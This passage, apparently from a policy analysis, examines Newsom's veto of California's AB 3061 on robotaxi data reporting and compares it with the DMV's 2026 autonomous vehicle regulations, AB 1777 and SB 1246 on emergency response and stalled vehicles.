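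The complaint about duplication had some basis, since the CPUC already collected miles and some incident data. But the committee's staff found the bill's requirements "much more granular and varied" and thought the bill might help close a gap. The federal argument was weak against AB 3061 because the bill set no standard for how a car had to be built or driven, and it adopted NHTSA's deadline for collision reports.

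Few legislators opposed AB 3061 at any stage. The first two Assembly committees approved it 12-1 and 10-1, the Appropriations Committee 12-3 and the full Assembly 61-3, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The Senate Transportation Committee passed it 11-2 and Senate Appropriations 5-2. Cortese, whose own bill had failed two months earlier, presented it on the Senate floor, where it passed 31-7 on August 27. The Assembly agreed to the Senate's amendments 65-4 the next day.

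### Newsom's reasons

On August 30, two days after that vote, the DMV released draft AV regulations for public comment, as it announced in California DMV's *DMV Seeks Input on California’s First-Ever Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2024). Newsom vetoed AB 3061 on September 27. In his veto message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), he wrote that he supported the bill's intent, but that its timeline was "infeasible" for the DMV, the draft regulations would address many of the same concerns, and future bills should not "duplicate existing efforts".

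The timeline objection had some merit for the first stage. The DMV would have had about ten months from the veto date to set collision deadlines and prepare to receive data on every AV in the state. But the final bill no longer required the department to publish reporting forms by July 2025, and it postponed the public database, probably the most demanding task, until 2028. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned the duty to publish reports within 90 days but not that it would begin more than three years later. He also did not explain which part of the work the DMV could not finish in time, or propose a later date.

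His argument about the draft was stronger. The California DMV's *Request for Informal Feedback on Proposed Draft Regulatory Language for Autonomous Vehicles* proposed that companies report disengagements, immobilizations and hard braking every month, during both testing and deployment. Crash reports would follow the federal order. In these respects the draft would have closed the same gap as AB 3061, with more frequent reports. It would also have given the DMV powers that the bill did not, allowing it to demand preliminary information about an incident within 24 to 72 hours and to reduce a company's fleet, hours or territory in response to safety problems instead of suspending its whole permit.

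The draft also weakened Newsom's first objection. If the DMV planned to process monthly reports on stalls and disengagements, the workload could hardly be the reason to reject quarterly and annual ones. The remaining disagreement was about the starting date. AB 3061 set one, while the DMV described its draft as "not a formal regulatory proposal" and had left blanks where the required test mileage would go. The DMV opened the formal process only the following year, with its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025).

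The department's summary of the draft also left out some of what Haney wanted. In it, the department promised greater "public transparency" but set no deadline for putting reports online, and it did not list traffic citations among the new data. The department acknowledged that how police could cite driverless cars was still unresolved.

Newsom's concern about duplication was reasonable, because a company might have had to apply both the statute's and the regulations' definitions of the same event. The DMV could have avoided most of this duplication by writing its rules to fit the bill, which allowed the department to require additional data and more frequent disengagement reports. A statute would also have set a minimum that the department could not later remove under pressure. Such pressure came as soon as October, when Puro (2024), writing for the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a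 carmakers' association, called the draft regulations' expanded reporting and compliance requirements "impracticable and overly burdensome".

### The truck bill and the response to the vetoes

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2286, Aguiar-Curry's second attempt to require a safety operator in heavy AVs. At the bill's first hearing, she said companies could still test and deploy self-driving trucks with an operator on board, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2024). State agencies would study the safety data and make recommendations, and the Legislature would then consider whether to allow trucks with nobody inside. Opponents considered the bill a de facto ban because it set no deadline for the Legislature to decide.

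The DMV draft was a much better reason for vetoing AB 2286 than for vetoing AB 3061. AB 2286 would have blocked the draft's plan for driverless trucks until the Legislature acted, whereas AB 3061 would have required much the same information that the DMV was proposing to collect. The draft would have allowed driverless trucks, after a period of testing with a safety driver, on roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour and on nearby access roads. It excluded passenger vehicles, hazardous materials and some other loads. Newsom also wrote that the backers of AB 2286 had not accepted several rounds of amendments offered by his office. He mentioned no such offer in his message on AB 3061.

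Trucking Dive reported that the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association praised both vetoes and said AB 3061 would have created contradictory and duplicative standards. The article also said Newsom objected to the truck bill because its timeline was unrealistic, but he raised that objection only to AB 3061.

Two of the Teamsters' California councils said in a joint statement that they were "incredibly disappointed" and promised to continue their efforts in the Legislature, in court, before city councils and at the ballot box (Teamsters, 2024). They claimed that more than 90 percent of state legislators supported AV regulation. A smaller share voted for the final version of AB 3061, with 96 of the 119 sitting members, or about 81 percent, in favor.

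AB 3061 received 31 votes in the Senate and 65 in the Assembly, four and eleven more than the Legislature needed to override the veto. But the Assembly had already begun its final recess of the two-year session when the veto arrived, and an override would have required many Democrats who had supported the bill to defy a governor of their own party. The Legislature did not override the veto, and it has not overridden any since 1979.

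## What the state adopted instead, September 2024 to December 2026

In September 2024, the month he vetoed AB 3061, Newsom signed AB 1777, by Assemblymember Phil Ting of San Francisco. It gave police a way to report traffic violations by driverless cars and emergency crews a way to reach the companies. Its requirements took effect in July 2026, two months after the DMV finished the regulations that Newsom had cited in his veto message. On September 30, 2026, he signed SB 1246, another robotaxi bill by Cortese, which did not try to license the vehicles.

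### Police notices and the emergency line

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees an AV violate the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The officer records the alleged violation, the time and place and the license plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself. The deployment rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* give the company 72 hours to forward the notice to the department, or 24 hours if the officer asked for a priority review because the car had put someone in danger.

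The rules attach no fine to a notice, although the Assembly Transportation Committee had expected AB 1777 to treat companies like human drivers. The consequences depend on the DMV, which can request video and sensor data, ask about similar incidents and restrict or suspend the company's permit, so a company with hundreds of notices would have reason to worry.

AB 1777 also requires a free telephone line for emergency officials, according to the statute text reprinted alongside Cortese's bill in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Whenever its cars are on the road, the company must answer within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know what the cars are doing. Each car also needs a two-way voice link that is answered within 30 seconds. The remote worker must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. These rules address the San Francisco Fire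 Department's complaint about voicemail.

Emergency officials can also send a "geofencing" message that identifies an area by address, intersection or coordinates. The company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This is the closest AB 1777 comes to local control over where robotaxis drive, but it covers only a "sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action," so a city could use it for a fire but not for a farmers market or the evening rush. An agency also has to plan ahead, because a company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information after the agency first asks to use the system.

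### How the DMV's draft changed

The DMV took almost 20 months to turn its draft of August 30, 2024 into binding rules. It published a formal proposal on April 25, 2025, accepted comments until June 9 and held a hearing in San Francisco the next day, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026). It then took comments on two revised versions, from December 3 to 18, 2025 and from January 21 to February 5, 2026. The DMV announced the final approval on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

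The final rules no longer require disengagement reports, which the 2024 draft would have extended to deployed cars. The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave it no meaningful insight into safety. Industry commenters had asked it to count system failures instead. A system failure is a malfunction that keeps the car from reliably doing its part of the driving, and the company reports one when a person in the driver's seat takes over in response.

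The DMV had a good argument that a cautious test driver who often takes control can make a safe car look bad. The argument is weaker for robotaxis, which have nobody in the driver's seat. Under a deployment permit, the duty to report system failures covers level 3 cars, in which a person must be ready to take over. These reports may therefore omit a robotaxi's repeated requests for help from remote staff.

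The DMV softened other parts of the draft as well. Reports on deployed cars are quarterly instead of monthly, and companies have to report hard braking regularly only during testing. The final version replaces the draft's fixed deadlines for preliminary information about an incident with a "good faith effort" within a reasonable time, although the DMV can set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected that the DMV had also accepted industry arguments against an outside indicator. Emergency crews could have used it to see whether a car was driving itself and whether it would stay stopped. The final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin.

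Under the adopted rules, the department can restrict a company's operations without suspending its whole permit, as it proposed in 2024. Its rules did not offer that option when it suspended Cruise. The restrictions can include requiring a person in the car. The department can also open an inquiry after a credible report from a local agency or a member of the public, which revives a little of the public reporting in Haney's original bill. Before deployment, a company must now submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

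The same package ended the ban on heavy driverless vehicles. Before a truck company can deploy, it must complete 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, ten times the distance required for light vehicles. Aguiar-Curry had meanwhile tried a third time to require safety operators with AB 33, this time in vehicles that deliver commercial goods to homes and businesses. The DMV did not include that requirement in its rules.

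### The reporting rules beside AB 3061

The table compares the final version of AB 3061 with the DMV's rules for robotaxis operating under a deployment permit. Its details on immobilization reports come from the testing rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which the deployment rules incorporate.

| | AB 3061, vetoed in 2024 | DMV rules, adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of reporting | July 31, 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 for quarterly reports |
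| Collisions | Report on events from 30 seconds before impact, plus what the company told NHTSA | Full federal crash report, plus sensor data and video if the DMV asks |
| Disengagements | Individual reports at least once a year, including cases that needed human intervention | None |
| Which stalls count | At least 180 seconds, anywhere on a public road | Any length, but only in an active travel lane and only if someone must drive or retrieve the car |
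| Details of each stall | Location to about a meter, length in seconds | Location to about 11 meters, length in minutes |
| What the car blocked | Traffic, bus lanes, rail tracks, emergency vehicles | Emergency vehicles, fire or police stations, emergency scenes, rail tracks |
| Miles | Quarterly, by vehicle and county | Quarterly, by vehicle |
| Traffic violations | Quarterly summaries | Each police notice within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent |
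| Access for local transport authorities | On request | No provision |
| Online publication | Within 90 days, from January 2028 | No deadline |

Newsom had predicted that the regulations would address many of the bill's concerns, and on the whole they do. A company must now report crashes, stalls and mileage after its cars enter regular service, which closes the main gap Haney identified. The DMV's rules are better than the bill on short stalls, since a car that blocks a fire engine for two minutes now counts as a reportable stall if someone has to drive it away. Reports of traffic violations also arrive much sooner under the DMV's rules.

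However, the definition of an immobilization leaves a large gap. If a car sits in an intersection for ten minutes and then drives itself away on advice from remote staff, nobody has driven or retrieved it, so the company could decide the stop does not count. The reporting form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way to clear a stalled car, which suggests the DMV may have meant to include some of these cases. AB 3061 would have covered these cases more reliably, either as immobilizations or as disengagements.

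Local agencies lost more information than the DMV did. The deployment rules give San Francisco's transportation agency no right to see the reports, and they do not require separate mileage figures for San Francisco and Los Angeles. The DMV could use exact locations to map the stalls, but without local mileage it could not calculate a reliable stall rate for one city from these reports.

The collision rule also depends partly on federal policy. It adopts the June 2025 version of NHTSA's reporting order and keeps those requirements in force in California if NHTSA rescinds the order. But it refers to "the equivalent if such a requirement is revised," so a company could argue that a weaker federal order would reduce what it must report to the state. AB 3061 itself listed much of the required content, so a change in the federal order would have affected it less.

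The DMV's quarterly reporting began about a year after the date in AB 3061, which gives some support to Newsom's other objection, that the bill's timeline was infeasible. But the department was also writing rules for trucks, remote staff and safety cases, and it could have asked how often robotaxis stalled before finishing all of them.

### The power outage of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power outage knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. They reportedly stalled more than 1,500 times, and the longest reported wait for help was 53 minutes. Comments on the DMV's first revised proposal had closed two days earlier, and AB 1777's emergency line was still six months away. If Newsom had signed AB 3061, Waymo would already have had to report every stall of at least 180 seconds.

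The outage also exposed a weakness in AB 1777. A telephone line with a 30-second limit helps a crew with one stalled car, but when hundreds stop at once, the company also needs enough remote workers to free them and enough field workers to move the rest. Conklin (2026) pointed out for the League of California Cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, that the law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene. Local emergency crews could be left to deal with the cars themselves.

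### SB 1246

SB 1246 went to its first committee in April 2026. SEIU California, a union of service workers, sponsored the bill, and labor, consumer and first-responder groups supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246*. AV companies and their associations opposed it. The League of California Cities, which had sponsored SB 915, also supported SB 1246, although the new bill offered cities far less.

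The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) argued that the bill added "rigid, prescriptive rules" instead of building on existing reforms. The foundation preferred performance-based standards, which set a result and let companies choose how to reach it. That was a reasonable objection to fixed staffing levels, since a company with better software should need fewer remote workers. It is weaker against a duty to send someone to a stranded car, because the existing rules set no standard for how soon a company had to remove one.

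Cortese gave up some of the most prescriptive provisions. GovBuddy's summary, which apparently describes an earlier version, includes at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis, a manual override to let first responders steer and brake any commercial AV, and a requirement that remote assistants and technicians hold California driver's licenses. None of these is in the law Newsom signed. The law's findings still call for everyone who gives a car remote input to be in the United States, but the binding section requires this only of remote drivers, who must also have a license valid in California. Remote assistants, who send the car guidance without driving it, can work abroad.

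The Senate passed the bill 27-9 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version 65-11 on August 30, and the Senate approved the amendments 28-7 the next day. As the bill went to the governor, Cortese said that companies could not "simply deploy vehicles and leave first responders to figure out the consequences" (Senator Dave Cortese's office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*).

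From July 1, 2028, a company must immediately dispatch a "local incident technician" when it learns that one of its cars is stuck, blocking traffic or creating a hazard, or when an emergency official or 911 center asks for one. The technician must be able to drive the car away or tow it. Police, firefighters, and traffic and parking enforcement staff can all make the request. By the same date, the DMV must adopt arrival-time guidelines that account for traffic, the type of road and the size of the fleet.

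Other provisions more directly address failures like those in the San Francisco outage. Companies must maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect to need at once. If a shared failure threatens to immobilize a substantial number of cars in one area, the company must immediately tell local governments and emergency dispatchers where the cars are. It must also send technicians to any cars it cannot recover remotely. The duty to have remote staff respond immediately does not apply when cellular service fails for reasons outside the company's control, so a disaster that takes down the phone network could still excuse a company from that duty.

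Companies will send the DMV quarterly records of immobilizations, obstructions, crashes, requests from emergency officials, and technicians' response times. The department must publish summary statistics for each company every quarter. This provides some of the public information that AB 3061 would have provided, but the summaries will not let outsiders examine each stall. The DMV may also share the records with the CPUC, which must still approve companies before they can charge fares.

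### What cities gained

Under the chaptered text, a city attorney or county counsel must file a civil suit to seek a fine, and a court decides whether the company pays. The money goes to the city or county that sued. The court can impose up to $5,000 for each violation of the duties to dispatch technicians and report fleetwide failures, and up to $10,000 for each commercial AV that interferes with emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. The headline of Moon (2026), *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, could give the impression that the state will issue fines automatically.

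*New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), describes the $5,000 penalty as covering "other violations." The law is narrower, and a city cannot use this penalty against a company that only sends its quarterly records late. The amounts are small for a large company, and a city may spend more on a lawsuit than it could win over one car. Suits make more sense after repeated failures or an event like the 2025 outage, although the court can consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

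Cities gained help in emergencies and some enforcement power, but not the control over robotaxi service that SB 915 would have given them. They still cannot require a local permit, cap fares, limit the number of cars or keep them off the road at rush hour. The DMV can now restrict fleets and hours, but only for safety reasons, so a city that wants fewer robotaxis because of congestion cannot rely on that power. A company must tell local authorities which streets it will use, at what hours and from what date, but it does not need their consent. Neither the DMV's deployment rules nor SB 1246 includes SB 915's requirement for equivalent wheelchair service.

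SB 1246 goes further than Cortese's first bill in one respect, by letting any city or county sue. Palo Alto and Los Angeles County, both left out of SB 915's final version, will therefore have the same remedy as San Francisco. The duties are also the same statewide, so companies can no longer object that each city will write its own.

### The stalled robotaxi under the new rules

In March 2026, a robotaxi stalled in front of a San Francisco fire engine for four minutes, a month before the DMV's regulations took effect and four months before AB 1777 required an emergency line.

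If the same thing happened in December 2026, the crew could reach the company within 30 seconds by telephone or through the car. The remote worker would have to be able to move the car as directed or let the crew move it. If the car had an override system, the company would have to give firefighters access to it. An officer who believed the car had broken a traffic law could issue a notice, and the DMV would receive it within three days.

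Because an employee had to drive the car away, the company would also include the stall in its quarterly report, as a four-minute stop that blocked an emergency vehicle. If the car had left on advice from a remote assistant, the company might not report the stall. In either case, San Francisco would have no automatic right to see the report and could not sue under SB 1246 for another year and a half.

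After July 1, 2028, the company would have to dispatch a technician as soon as it learned of the stall, even if the fire crew had not asked for one. If it failed to, San Francisco could seek up to $5,000. The city could not seek the $10,000 penalty for a four-minute delay. The 30-minute limit starts only when an official requests a technician. If the crew first spent ten minutes trying to resolve the problem by phone, the car could block a fire engine for 35 minutes without reaching the limit.
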